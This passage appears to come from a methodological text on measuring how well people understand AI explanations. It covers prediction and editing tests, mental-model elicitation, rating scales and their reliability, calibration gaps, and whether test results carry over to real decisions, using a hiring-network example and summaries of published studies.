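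With LIME, the first word people replaced in a review came from the most strongly highlighted fifth of the text 67.2% of the time, more often than with any other method. LIME's failure was therefore not due to people ignoring its highlights. But editing the words it highlighted lowered the model's confidence less than edits guided by integrated gradients or the imitation model.

An editing score can overstate understanding because people can succeed by trial and error. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average and saw the effect of each one, which may be how people without explanations flipped 12.4% of the test reviews. To find out what an applicant already understands, the company should let her submit one altered form without showing her any scores before she submits it.

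People can also make edits mechanically. About one in five edits by the group with cue words used a word from the list, and a person can insert such words without knowing why they matter or whether they will still work after the company retrains its model. The rules about which edits are allowed also matter. An applicant who can raise her score by adding the word "leadership" to her form has learned something true about the network, but probably not what the company wanted to teach her.

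### Explaining in one's own words

People can change a system's output for a review or spot a disadvantaged group while being quite mistaken about how the system works, so researchers have to ask them what they think it does. *Measures for explainable AI* lists eleven methods for eliciting these mental models. The table applies five of them to the hiring manager.

| Method | What the manager does | Main drawback |
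|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Says what she is thinking while she works through applications | Researchers need a lot of time to transcribe and analyse the recordings |
| Teach-back | Explains in her own words how the network scores applicants | People can overestimate how well they understand, and researchers have to code the answers |
| Diagram | Draws the inputs and how they affect each other and the score | Drawing can take a long time |
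| Nearest match | Picks the description closest to her own view from several | It gives only a quick glimpse of what she thinks |
| Glitch detection | Says what is wrong with a flawed description of the network | Researchers have to build in the flaws |

Hoffman and colleagues recommend scoring a participant's free account or diagram by breaking it into propositions, which are single claims that relate one thing to another. In their example, an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contains six propositions, one of which is that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. The researcher calculates what percentage of the expert's propositions appear in the participant's account, as a sign of how complete the participant's mental model is.

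Suppose the developer's account of the hiring network contains six claims. The manager mentions three of them, but also says wrongly that the network uses applicants' photographs. She scores 50% for completeness, the same as she would without the mistake, so a researcher should count false claims separately. The developer's account must also be correct, since otherwise people who know that one of its claims is false lose marks for leaving it out.

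Two people can disagree about whether a vague sentence expresses a proposition. Researchers therefore write a codebook with rules and examples, and two coders apply it separately to the same answers. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 70 of 100 statements as correct and the other 30 as incorrect, and they agree on 84. If each had chosen which 70 to mark as correct at random, they would have agreed on 58% of the statements on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A high kappa shows that the coders apply the rules in the same way, but the rules may still reward the wrong things.

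Deciding what the rules should reward is difficult, as a recent study of AI agents illustrates. An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built an agent that stops after each important step, shows the formula it used, explains what it did and lets the user correct it. Sixteen people used this agent for one task and, for another, an ordinary agent that made all its changes and then summarised them. After each task, they explained aloud what the agent had done and why.

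Coders looked for five things in each explanation: steps or results, reasons why a change had happened, formulas, mistakes by the agent, and specific columns, cells or values. The measure of depth was the number of coded segments, which averaged 4.38 for the agent that worked step by step and 2.94 for the ordinary one, a statistically significant difference. People completed about half of the subtasks with either agent (53% and 50%), so task success alone would not have shown the difference in their explanations.

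However, people can score higher by saying more. Someone who names four cells can score higher than someone who gives the one reason that matters. The step-by-step agent had also shown its users formulas and explanations that they could repeat. Sabouri and colleagues report that the coders settled disagreements by discussion, but this doesn't show how often the coders disagreed at first. A stronger measure would count only correct statements and add a question about a spreadsheet that the participants had not seen.

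Asking for an explanation can also change the understanding being measured. Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that people learn by explaining things to themselves, and that they realise how little they know when they have to explain something in detail. If the manager explains the network before she predicts its scores, her predictions may improve. It is usually safer to put the prediction test first.

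Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not make better predictions. In another, people controlled a simulated factory process well despite limited and partly wrong ideas about it. To save effort, they suggest giving the tasks that elicit mental models to only 10 to 12 representative participants. If participants with better mental models also perform better, later studies can measure performance alone. With so few people, though, researchers could detect only a strong relationship.

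### Building a knowledge test

A knowledge test combines several kinds of question in one score. Verheyden and colleagues found no validated questionnaire about fairness measures, so they wrote their own, with nine questions worth 12.5 points in total. Fact questions made up 16% of the points, prediction questions 36% and explanations 48%.

One fact question asked what it means if a group has an "impact ratio" of 0.75. This is the rate at which the algorithm suggests vacancies to that group, divided by the rate for the most privileged group. If the algorithm suggests a vacancy to 10% of men and 7.5% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. A prediction question asked what would happen to the overall fairness score if one of the measures it combines got much worse. An explanation question showed an overall score of 78% and asked what it meant and where it came from. Participants earned half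 a point for each of four ideas, such as that higher is better or that the score combines several measures, and lost half a point for incorrect information.

Two researchers independently marked 10% of the written answers. Their agreement was 0.728 on weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones. One of them then marked the rest. This is a common way to save time, but most of the scores therefore depend on one person's judgement.

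Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark, but people can guess. With four options, someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will get a quarter of the remaining 60% right, and score 55%. If people either know an answer or guess blindly, a researcher can reverse the calculation:

share known = (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

This corrects a score of 55% to 40%. People can often rule out one or two options, so the corrected scores still overstate what they know. Verheyden and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option, but only 4 of the 70 participants chose it for the impact ratio.

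Straight after that question, people had to explain the impact ratio in their own words. On the first attempt, before using the dashboard for the main tasks, 40 people chose the right option. Only 18 of them earned full marks for their explanation and 16 earned none, even though they could still see the multiple-choice options and copy from them.

Conversely, 11 of the 30 people who had chosen a wrong option or "I don't know" earned full marks for their explanation. This was partly because the two questions tested slightly different things. People could earn full marks by writing that the ratio is about unfairness to groups and compares a group with the most privileged one, even if they couldn't say what 0.75 means. Some people who earned no marks for their explanation may have known the answer but not bothered to write it down. When another question asked for the reasons behind an answer,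 one participant wrote only "because it is very clear".

If the 26 people who chose wrong options were all guessing, another 8 or 9 probably guessed correctly. That would leave about 31 who knew the answer, close to the 29 who gave a full explanation. But only 18 people both chose the right option and gave a full explanation. Correcting for guessing can therefore give a plausible figure for a group while doing little to identify which individuals understand. This is a serious limitation for a company that has to decide which managers may oversee its network. The company should test each important point with several questions in different formats.

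The test as a whole was hard, with a median score of 39.6% before people used the dashboard for the main tasks and 43.2% afterwards. These scores did not predict who would find the disadvantaged group, which counts against the test only if it was meant to measure that ability. Managers might need the knowledge the test covers to choose between fairness measures or justify a decision, but Verheyden and colleagues did not check this.

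### Knowing what an explanation leaves out

A knowledge test can also check whether people draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. For example, the rejected applicant might assume from her chart that an employment gap lowers everyone's score by nine points.

In *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), nine people without training in machine learning studied explanations of a single decision about a credit card limit. One explanation used curves to show how this applicant's score would change if one fact about him changed and everything else stayed the same. All nine assumed the trends would hold for other applicants. When they saw several kinds of explanation side by side, many used the extra information to confirm what they already believed.

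Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Each person answered ten questions about either feature attributions or curves, and could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation". That was the right answer to six of the questions, including whether a pattern held for all applicants. On those six, people given only the explanation and a short note about it were right 28.7% of the time for attributions and 16.4% for curves. These figures combine all six questions, so they don't show how often people wrongly generalized from a single decision. The people in this group who saw attributions were right 67.6% of the time on the questions that attributions could answer, so a test with only those questions would have made their understanding look much better.

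Other participants had practised with a chatbot that told them when an explanation could not answer their question and offered one that could. In a test without the chatbot, they recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions about attributions and 60.6% of those about curves.

Such a test could reward people for being suspicious of everything. Someone who always answered "cannot tell" would get six of the ten questions right without looking at the explanation. Reporting scores separately for answerable and unanswerable questions makes it possible to check for this. It probably did not happen here, because people who had used the chatbot also did better on the answerable questions about attributions (80.4%).

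### Measuring understanding during a dialogue

When people learn by asking questions, testing them only at the end does not show when they understood something. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested people before, during and after they received explanations of a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

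Participants first judged ten people's incomes using only what they already knew. In the learning phase, they saw ten cases with the model's outputs and explanations, and after each case they predicted the output for a slightly altered version. Finally, they returned to the first ten people and predicted the model's outputs without explanations. One group received all the explanations as a written report. The other chose from a list of prepared questions in a chat window, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one changed.

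The group that asked questions did significantly better on the final test. The groups did not differ significantly in their performance during the learning phase, how well they thought they understood the model, or how confident they were in their final predictions. Tests in the middle of a dialogue can therefore miss a difference that shows up later. The altered versions closely resembled the cases people had just studied, so people may have been able to answer without learning much about the model in general.

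Subtracting the first score from the last would also not give a gain in understanding, because Mindlin and colleagues marked the first test against people's real incomes and the last against the model's outputs. The comparison between the two groups is still fair, because they started with similar scores.

A greater concern is that only 107 of the 200 participants remained in the analysis. The researchers removed, among others, people who justified their final answers with an attribute that had been filled with random values. These people may have been inattentive, but they may equally have misunderstood the model, and removing them makes both groups look better. The final groups had 54 and 53 people, which makes it less likely that the exclusions produced the difference between them.

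People who asked more questions about particular attributes tended to score higher (correlation 0.51). Such questions may have taught them more, or people who already understood the model better may have known what to ask. Researchers could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people different sets of questions.

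## Asking people how well they understand

The hiring company could ask its managers to rate the statement "I understand how the network scores applicants" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), instead of testing them. This takes seconds and needs no answer key. But the answers measure perceived understanding, and a manager can honestly choose 5 without being able to predict any score. Perceived understanding is also hard to measure well, so researchers have to write their questions carefully.

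### Building and checking a scale

A single statement measures a feeling poorly, because each manager may read it differently and a researcher can't tell how much of one answer is chance. Researchers therefore usually write several statements about the same feeling and average the answers. Each statement is called an item, and the set is called a scale.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a scale to measure how well people feel they can predict a system. They asked 40 people online what understanding or predicting an AI system meant to them, and used the answers to help write 60 items. After six experts rated the items for relevance and clarity, the researchers dropped 21. Another 25 people rephrased the remaining items in their own words and explained how they had chosen their answers. Some said they felt neutral but had picked 5 on a scale from 1 to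 7, where the midpoint is 4, so the researchers gave every point a verbal label. They kept 12 items after these interviews, then used ratings from 200 more people to help cut the list to six.

Researchers use factor analysis to check which items belong together. It uses the correlations between all pairs of items to find a few underlying qualities, called factors, that could explain those correlations. Suppose managers who agree with "I know what the score means" also tend to agree with "I know which applicants score well", but neither answer is closely related to their answer to "The charts are pleasant to look at". The first two items probably share a factor, and the third belongs to another. An item's loading measures how closely it follows a factor, and a value near 1 means very closely. Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to find a grouping, then confirmatory factor analysis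 to check whether it also fits new data. They name the factors themselves after reading the items, and the names they choose can overstate what the items measure.

The usual measure of how well a scale's items agree with one another, its internal consistency, is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k items:

alpha = (k ÷ (k − 1)) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

If all items vary equally, this simplifies to a formula that needs only k and the average correlation r between pairs of items:

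alpha = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The six items that Schuff and colleagues kept had an average correlation of 0.804, so alpha is 4.824 ÷ 5.02, or 0.961. Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.7 as acceptable.

A high alpha is easy to overrate. Alpha rises with the number of items, so at an average correlation of only 0.3, three items give an alpha of 0.56 and twenty give 0.90. A high alpha also doesn't show that a scale measures a single thing. For example, a scale could have two groups of three items, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and none between the groups. The average correlation would be 0.32 and alpha would be 0.74, although the scale would measure two unrelated qualities. Researchers can also raise alpha by asking nearly the same question six times. Managers who overestimate themselves on every item answer consistently, so alpha cannot show that they are wrong.

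To check that a scale measures what it is meant to measure, researchers need to compare it with other measures. Its scores should correlate strongly with scores on scales for closely related qualities and weakly with scores on scales for unrelated ones. For a scale of perceived understanding, the most informative comparison is with a test that has right answers.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

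Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction as how well people feel they understand the system or process being explained. Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale therefore largely measures perceived understanding. It has eight items, rated from 1 to 5, such as "From the explanation, I understand how the [tool] works". Other items cover whether the explanation seems complete, is useful for the person's goals, and lets them judge when to trust the tool. The 2023 version, in *Measures for explainable AI*, leaves out the trust item.

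At a meeting of explainable AI researchers, 35 people judged whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful or unnecessary. Many found an item about irrelevant details confusing, and the final scale omits it. Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things such as cruise control and hurricane forecasting. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. Eight items rated from 1 to 5 give at most 40 points, so these totals must come from a longer version or a wider range of answers. The difference was large but, with so few raters, not statistically significant.

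Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation between items of 0.71, but one of these figures is probably a mistake. By the formula for alpha, eight items with an average correlation of 0.71 should give an alpha of about 0.95, while an alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation of about 0.43.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, which is more than this evidence supports. The bad explanations they used were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors. People who rate those poorly might still rate a fluent but uninformative explanation highly.

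### The Feature Understandability Scale

An applicant can't make sense of a bar chart if she doesn't know what one of its labels means. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) therefore ask people to rate how well they understand a system's inputs, or features, so that developers can prefer inputs that people understand. They arrived at 28 questionnaire items through interviews with six experts, two small focus groups and a pilot study with 89 people. Then 1,440 people each rated three of nine inputs from medicine, lending and hiring, such as total cholesterol or a job candidate's "personality score".

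Rossberg and colleagues used half of the participants for an exploratory factor analysis and the other half for a confirmatory one. They ended up with eight items for numerical inputs and nine for categorical ones, such as the type of loan. Both versions have two factors, and a one-factor model fitted the data much worse. For numerical inputs, the first factor has five items, including "I know what this feature measures", which has a loading of 0.85. The second has three items about whether the input is important for the outcome, whether the system should use it, and whether its influence is fair.

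Those three items load strongly on the same factor (0.85 to 0.88), but they are hardly about understanding. Rossberg and colleagues had themselves rejected a focus group's suggestion to ask about fairness and bias as unrelated to understanding. Suppose an auditor knows exactly what "months of parental leave" means and thinks the network should ignore it. She chooses 5 for the first five items and 1 for the other three, and averages 3.5. A manager who is unsure what the input covers, but sees nothing wrong with using it, chooses 3 for the first five and 5 for the other three, and averages 3.75. The scale would rank the manager above the auditor. The company could avoid this by using only the first factor or reporting the two factors separately.

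Rossberg and colleagues define understanding as grasping a concept well enough to explain it to someone else. But their participants did not have to explain any of the inputs, so the study cannot show whether people who said they knew what a personality score measures could have explained it.

### The Perceived System Predictability scale

The scale by Schuff and colleagues has six items, including "The system behaves in a predictable manner" and "I can tell which responses the system will likely give". According to the researchers, someone may feel unable to predict a system either because she has not seen enough of its outputs or because the system is inconsistent. They wrote two items for each reason and two for predictability overall. Answers to all six were so closely related that the researchers recommend simply averaging them.

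To check the scale, researchers showed people one of five versions of an invented classifier that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. Some versions came with fewer examples, and some gave different outputs for the same shape. Ratings differed between the versions roughly as intended, although four of the ten pairs were too similar for the scale to distinguish.

Another 200 people then used the scale to rate a working classifier, which judged restaurant reviews by adding up positive and negative scores for their words. They first studied 20 examples and predicted the outputs for new sentences. Their ratings of how predictable the classifier was had almost no correlation (0.05) with how well they predicted it. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people made worse predictions but rated the classifier just as predictable. People who saw heatmaps gave higher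 ratings than people who saw bar charts of the same information, but their predictions were no better.

A more flexible analysis that allowed for curved relationships and accounted for people's trust and other ratings did link higher perceived predictability to moderately better predictions. So the ratings may contain some information about accuracy, but a researcher could not use them to predict a particular person's accuracy. Hase and Bansal had also found that students' ratings of explanations did not predict how well they did in simulation tests.

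The scale's relation to similar questionnaires raises a different doubt. Scores correlated at 0.25 with a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, at 0.56 with trust, and at 0.86 with an existing scale for how transparent, understandable and predictable a system seems. Random error in both scales lowers a correlation, and researchers can estimate what it would be without the error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(alpha of one scale × alpha of the other)

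Corrected for random error, the correlation between the two scales is 0.856 ÷ √(0.874 × 0.852), or about 0.99. People seem to have reported almost the same feeling on both. Schuff and colleagues argue that the scales differ, citing the higher correlation among the three parts of their own scale, which averages 0.89. But that average comes from the study with shapes, where the answers contained less random error.

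### The illusion of explanatory depth

Oddly, people did not notice when the review classifier became less predictable. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the classifier. Nobody has a prior opinion about whether an orange square belongs in class A, so people who saw the shapes had to think about what they knew about the classifier.

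They connect this with the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, explain step by step how the devices work, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower because people had discovered gaps in their understanding while trying to explain devices that had merely felt familiar.

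The company could use the same procedure. A manager rates her understanding of the network as 6 out of 7. She then writes down how it turns an application form into a score. When she gets to "it looks at the employment gap", she realises she doesn't know whether the length of the gap matters or only whether there is one, and she lowers her rating to 3.

Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar illusion with AI explanations in 2021. According to the summary in *Beyond Satisfaction*, people who saw explanations of individual outputs believed they understood more than those explanations could teach them, especially if they had no expertise in the field. They lowered their ratings of their own understanding after a test of their mental models.

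Both ratings are useful. The first is closer to how the manager feels at work, where nobody asks her to explain the network. The second is probably more accurate, but the drop alone does not prove it, because a difficult writing task might lead someone who understands the network well to give herself a lower rating. The researcher needs a test score to find out which rating was more accurate.

### Empty explanations

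An uninformative explanation can also make people feel that they understand. The rejected applicant might read that "the system considered all the information on your form and found that it did not reach the required level". This is true of everyone who scored below 70. Researchers call such explanations placebic, after the placebo in medical trials. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues found that people often accept an uninformative reason for a small inconvenience.

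*Beyond Satisfaction* compares empty explanations with ones people can act on. Its 189 participants chose the age at which one or two people should start drawing a US Social Security pension to get the most money over their lifetimes. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best answer. One group saw only that answer, while a second also read an empty explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The third group read an actionable explanation, which said that the person would live long and should therefore file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without explanations.

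In the test, people who had read actionable explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read empty ones and 2.87 for those who had read none. Among these errors, only the difference between the actionable and empty groups was statistically significant. The actionable group also earned significantly larger bonuses for accurate answers than the group without explanations.

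Satisfaction ratings did not reflect the difference. The two groups' ratings of the program that gave the explanations were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. This is not surprising, because the scale included items such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", and people can enjoy an agent without learning anything from it.

Other items, such as "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better," came closer to measuring perceived understanding. The actionable group rated these about 0.3 standard deviations higher. With 63 people in each group, this difference could have been due to chance, but the researchers could not show that the ratings were equal either. A study would need roughly 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. So the experiment is good evidence against measuring understanding by asking people whether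 they are satisfied, but weaker evidence against asking whether an explanation helped them understand.

People who did better in the test also gave those items higher ratings (the correlation with their error was −0.32). They may have been reporting how the test had gone rather than judging their own understanding, because they saw their error and bonus after every test case and filled in the questionnaire afterwards. To find out whether people can judge their own understanding, researchers should collect the ratings before giving any feedback.

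### A rating without a test

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether a language model can make charts from explanation methods easier to understand. The 128 participants looked at seven charts, including a LIME chart about heart attack risk and a heatmap of a circuit board. They saw each one once on its own and once next to a text by GPT-5.6 Sol that explained how to read the chart and what it meant in this case. Each time, they rated the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5.

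The average rating rose from 3.61 without the text to 3.96 with it. The increase appeared with all seven charts, was larger for people who had used explanation tools less often, and was about the same among the 75 participants who passed every attention check. An earlier group of 63 people, who read texts by an older language model, reported a similar increase. The texts almost certainly made people feel they understood more.

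The study cannot show whether participants actually understood more, because it did not test them. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have improved people's understanding or only created an illusion of it. An illusion is quite plausible given the item, because four of the seven charts explained a single output, and a heatmap of one circuit board gives little basis for saying how the model works in general.

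The study also can't show which part of the text raised the ratings. The circuit board text said that heatmaps had increased inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, because the researchers had asked the language model for such figures. That may reassure readers, but it doesn't explain how the inspection model finds faults. A third condition with an equally long but uninformative text would have shown how much of the increase came from having something to read. People spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, a difference that could be due to chance, although the circuit board text was about 200 words long. The text may have saved them time working out the chart, or they may have skimmed it.

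Trust also rose, from 3.76 to 4.01, and statistically the rise in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of this increase. But the same people gave both ratings about the same page, so a generally good impression could have raised both. The reported alpha of 0.806 doesn't rule this out, because it compares answers to one item across the seven charts. It means that people who gave one chart a high rating tended to rate the others highly too, which could happen simply because some people are always confident.

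A few questions with right answers would have made the result much more informative. For example, the circuit board text explained that yellow areas show where the model detected an anomaly, not what kind of defect it is. The researchers could have tested understanding of the chart by asking whether yellow indicates the type of defect, and understanding of the model by having people predict its output for a new board. Truss and colleagues recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks before anyone relies on such texts where the stakes are high.

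### What ratings are good for

People may stop using a system they feel they don't understand, even if they would do well in a test. They may also see no reason to question a system they wrongly feel they understand. The rejected applicant, for instance, is unlikely to ask for a better explanation if she is satisfied with the one she has. Schrills and colleagues (2024) argue that users' experience of a system is crucial to how they choose and control their actions and how they assess their own abilities. If so, perceived understanding is worth measuring in its own right, although researchers should check for each system whether it predicts what people do.

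Schuff and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which students learned more in classes where they took an active part than in lectures, but felt that they had learned less. Teachers who looked only at test results would have missed this feeling, which could put students off the better method. Similarly, a demanding but effective training course might leave a company's managers convinced that they don't understand the network. The company would then do better to show them their test results than to replace the course.

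Ratings can also help designers find what people dislike about an explanation. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), the best predictors of satisfaction were whether a suggested change seemed feasible and whether the explanation seemed trustworthy and complete. Complexity was relatively independent of satisfaction, so designers may be able to add detail without annoying people. These findings help designers make explanations that applicants will accept, but, as with usability, people sometimes prefer the option they perform worse with.

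### The calibration gap

A researcher who has both a rating and a test score can ask how well they match. She can't just subtract one from the other, because a 4 on a five-point scale means "agree somewhat" and does not correspond to any percentage of right answers. It is easier to ask about the test itself. After a manager has predicted whether each of 20 applicants scored at least 70, and before she learns how she did, the researcher asks how many she thinks she got right. Then:

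calibration gap = expected share correct − actual share correct

A positive gap means that she overestimates herself, and a negative one that she underestimates herself. Suppose the company randomly assigns its managers to three groups, with these average results:

| Explanation | Expected correct | Actually correct | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | −5 points |
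| Empty text | 15 of 20 (75%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | +15 points |
| Useful charts | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 0 points |

Managers who read the empty text expected to do as well as those who saw the charts, but they did only as well on the test as managers with no explanation. The text led them to believe they could predict three more applicants in 20 than they could, so they may check the network's scores less often. The company would miss this harm if it looked only at managers' expectations or only at their test results.

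The company should report the gap together with the test score, because a manager who expects to get 10 of 20 right by guessing, and does, has a gap of zero without understanding the network. It should also report how much the gap varies between people, because one manager at +30 points and another at −30 average out to zero. It can only compare gaps from the same test. People's expectations often don't fully adjust to how hard the questions are, so an easier quiz could make managers look less overconfident.

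*Measures for explainable AI* recommends collecting a confidence rating with each prediction. Unlike a single question at the end of the test, these ratings can show whether a manager knows which of her predictions are doubtful. Suppose two managers each get 15 of 20 predictions right and are 75% confident on average, so neither has a gap between confidence and accuracy. One is 75% confident about every applicant, while the other is 90% confident about the 15 she gets right and 30% confident about the five she gets wrong. Only the second manager can tell when to take a closer look at an application. The researcher can capture this difference by reporting each manager's average confidence separately for right and wrong predictions.

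## Checking whether test results hold in real decisions

A test of understanding asks the hiring manager about the network, but at work she is thinking about applicants. She can glance at an applicant's score, ignore the bar chart beside it and still finish her shortlist. A test has criterion validity if test scores are related to an outcome outside the test, called the criterion, such as how many wrongly scored applicants she notices in an ordinary week. When the outcome comes later than the test, this form of criterion validity is called predictive validity.

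The company could check this by giving its managers a prediction test and then, for two months, including in their normal work past applications whose scores it knows are wrong. It would then calculate the correlation between test scores and the number of wrong scores each manager noticed. With about 85 managers, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. It should also measure how well the managers judge applicants without the network, because a skilled recruiter may do well at both tasks without knowing much about the network.

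A researcher comparing explanation methods also needs to know whether the method that does best in the test does best at work. A test that ranks managers correctly could still rank the methods in the wrong order.

### Predicting an AI's judgement and using it

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results about two types of explanation carry over from a prediction task to a real one. Both online experiments used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI, which judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time. Example-based explanations showed four other meals that the AI treated as similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, so that people could reason from general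 facts about those ingredients.

In the first experiment, people saw the true fat content of each meal and predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed data from 183. In the second, people made their own judgements about the meals. The researchers recruited 113 people and analysed data from 102. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. Those 65 saw one type of explanation for half of the meals and the other type for the rest.

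| | Predicting the AI: examples | Predicting the AI: rules | Judging the meal: examples | Judging the meal: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this type | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers where the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred opposite types of explanation in the two experiments. In the real task, they also caught more of the AI's errors when the explanations used examples, the type they trusted less. The 15-percentage-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and about a third of the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. But each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each type, so the advantage was roughly half an error per person. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up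 and got the same main results.

When the AI was right, people did about equally well with examples (78%) and rules (81%), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Explanations of either type seemed to help a little, since people who saw them answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only recommendations and 46% for people without the AI. However, the test comparing 74% with 68% treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests.

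In the first experiment, people predicted the AI equally well with both types (64%), so that experiment alone would not have revealed the difference in catching errors. Its participants preferred the type that later proved better for catching errors, but preferences during the real task would have led a designer to choose the worse type.

But the prediction test had a weakness. People could see the true fat content, so anyone who ignored the explanations and gave the true answer every time would have scored about 75%, well above the 64% average. Balancing the AI's right and wrong answers, as Hase and Bansal did, would have prevented this. A better prediction test might have detected the difference. The two experiments also had different participants, so we cannot tell from them whether the people who predict an AI best also use it best.

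### Following a model that people can predict

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with apartment prices, involving 3,800 participants in total, in which the same people predicted a model's outputs and used the model. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not change them later to fit the results.

The researchers wanted to vary only how the model was presented, so they built the two-input and eight-input versions to give the same rounded predictions on the ordinary apartments. If the eight-input version had been more accurate, people might have followed it for that reason alone.

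In the first experiment, the visible two-input formula made the model easier to predict, but people did not follow the model more closely. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and cut prices to a tenth, bringing them close to the US median, in case New York prices had confused participants. The results were nearly the same.

The model's large mistakes came from how it priced bathrooms. The New York version added $350,000 for each one, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In both experiments, people who could see a formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price. For a less unusual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, how the model was presented made no clear difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's.

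The third experiment changed the order. Its 999 participants estimated all twelve prices before they knew there was a model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,100,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two-input model with a visible formula and the eight-input model without one. Whether the researchers described the source of the predictions as a model or a human expert also made no significant difference. This time, people who saw a formula were not significantly worse at correcting the mistakes.

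Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest information overload as one reason for this. A screen full of numbers may have distracted people from the strange floor plan. In the third experiment, participants had already looked at each apartment without those numbers.

The other is anchoring, where people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people priced each apartment with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who saw the formula had correctly guessed that the prediction would be very high. Those who did not see it guessed lower because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the missing bedrooms. Their lower guesses may have pulled their own price estimates in the right direction. Asking a test question just before a decision can change the decision, so it is safer to separate the two.

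The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing and showed about half of the participants a red notice pointing out the unusual apartments. Without the notice, people who saw the formula still stayed closer to the inflated prices, so anchoring on their own guesses cannot be the whole explanation. Seeing the formula made no significant difference among people who were shown the notice.

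This fits the overload explanation but does not quite establish it. In the notice, the researchers described what was odd and asked people to take it into account. That might also have helped people who had noticed the extra bathrooms but trusted the formula to deal with them. The researchers did not record where people looked.

### Attention or understanding

One could reply that these experiments reveal limits of attention and motivation but provide little evidence about understanding. On this view, a manager who passes a prediction test but overlooks a wrong score on a busy afternoon still understands the network, and her test result was accurate.

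Buçinca and colleagues' explanation of their results supports this. People avoid mental effort when they can. A prediction task directs their attention to the AI, whereas in a real task they can accept a recommendation without studying the explanation. The researchers also asked 11 people to do the real task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred examples, like most people in the prediction experiment and unlike most people who had done the real task in silence. Perhaps having to talk made them study the explanations. This is weak evidence, since there were only 11 people and most were graduate students, but researchers who use thinking aloud to study how people normally work should consider this possibility.

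The reply may justify keeping the prediction test as a measure of understanding, but it is not a reason to expect that an explanation will help the company's managers at work. The reply is also unproven for the people who missed errors, because neither group of researchers checked whether those people could have found the errors by looking carefully.

The company could check this by testing each manager twice. It first hides ten wrong scores among her ordinary applications. Later it gives her ten similar wrong scores mixed with thirty right ones, asks her to examine the network's score on every form, and allows plenty of time. If she notices three at first and nine later, she probably misses wrong scores at work because she isn't paying enough attention to them. If she notices three and then four, she probably can't tell which scores are wrong.

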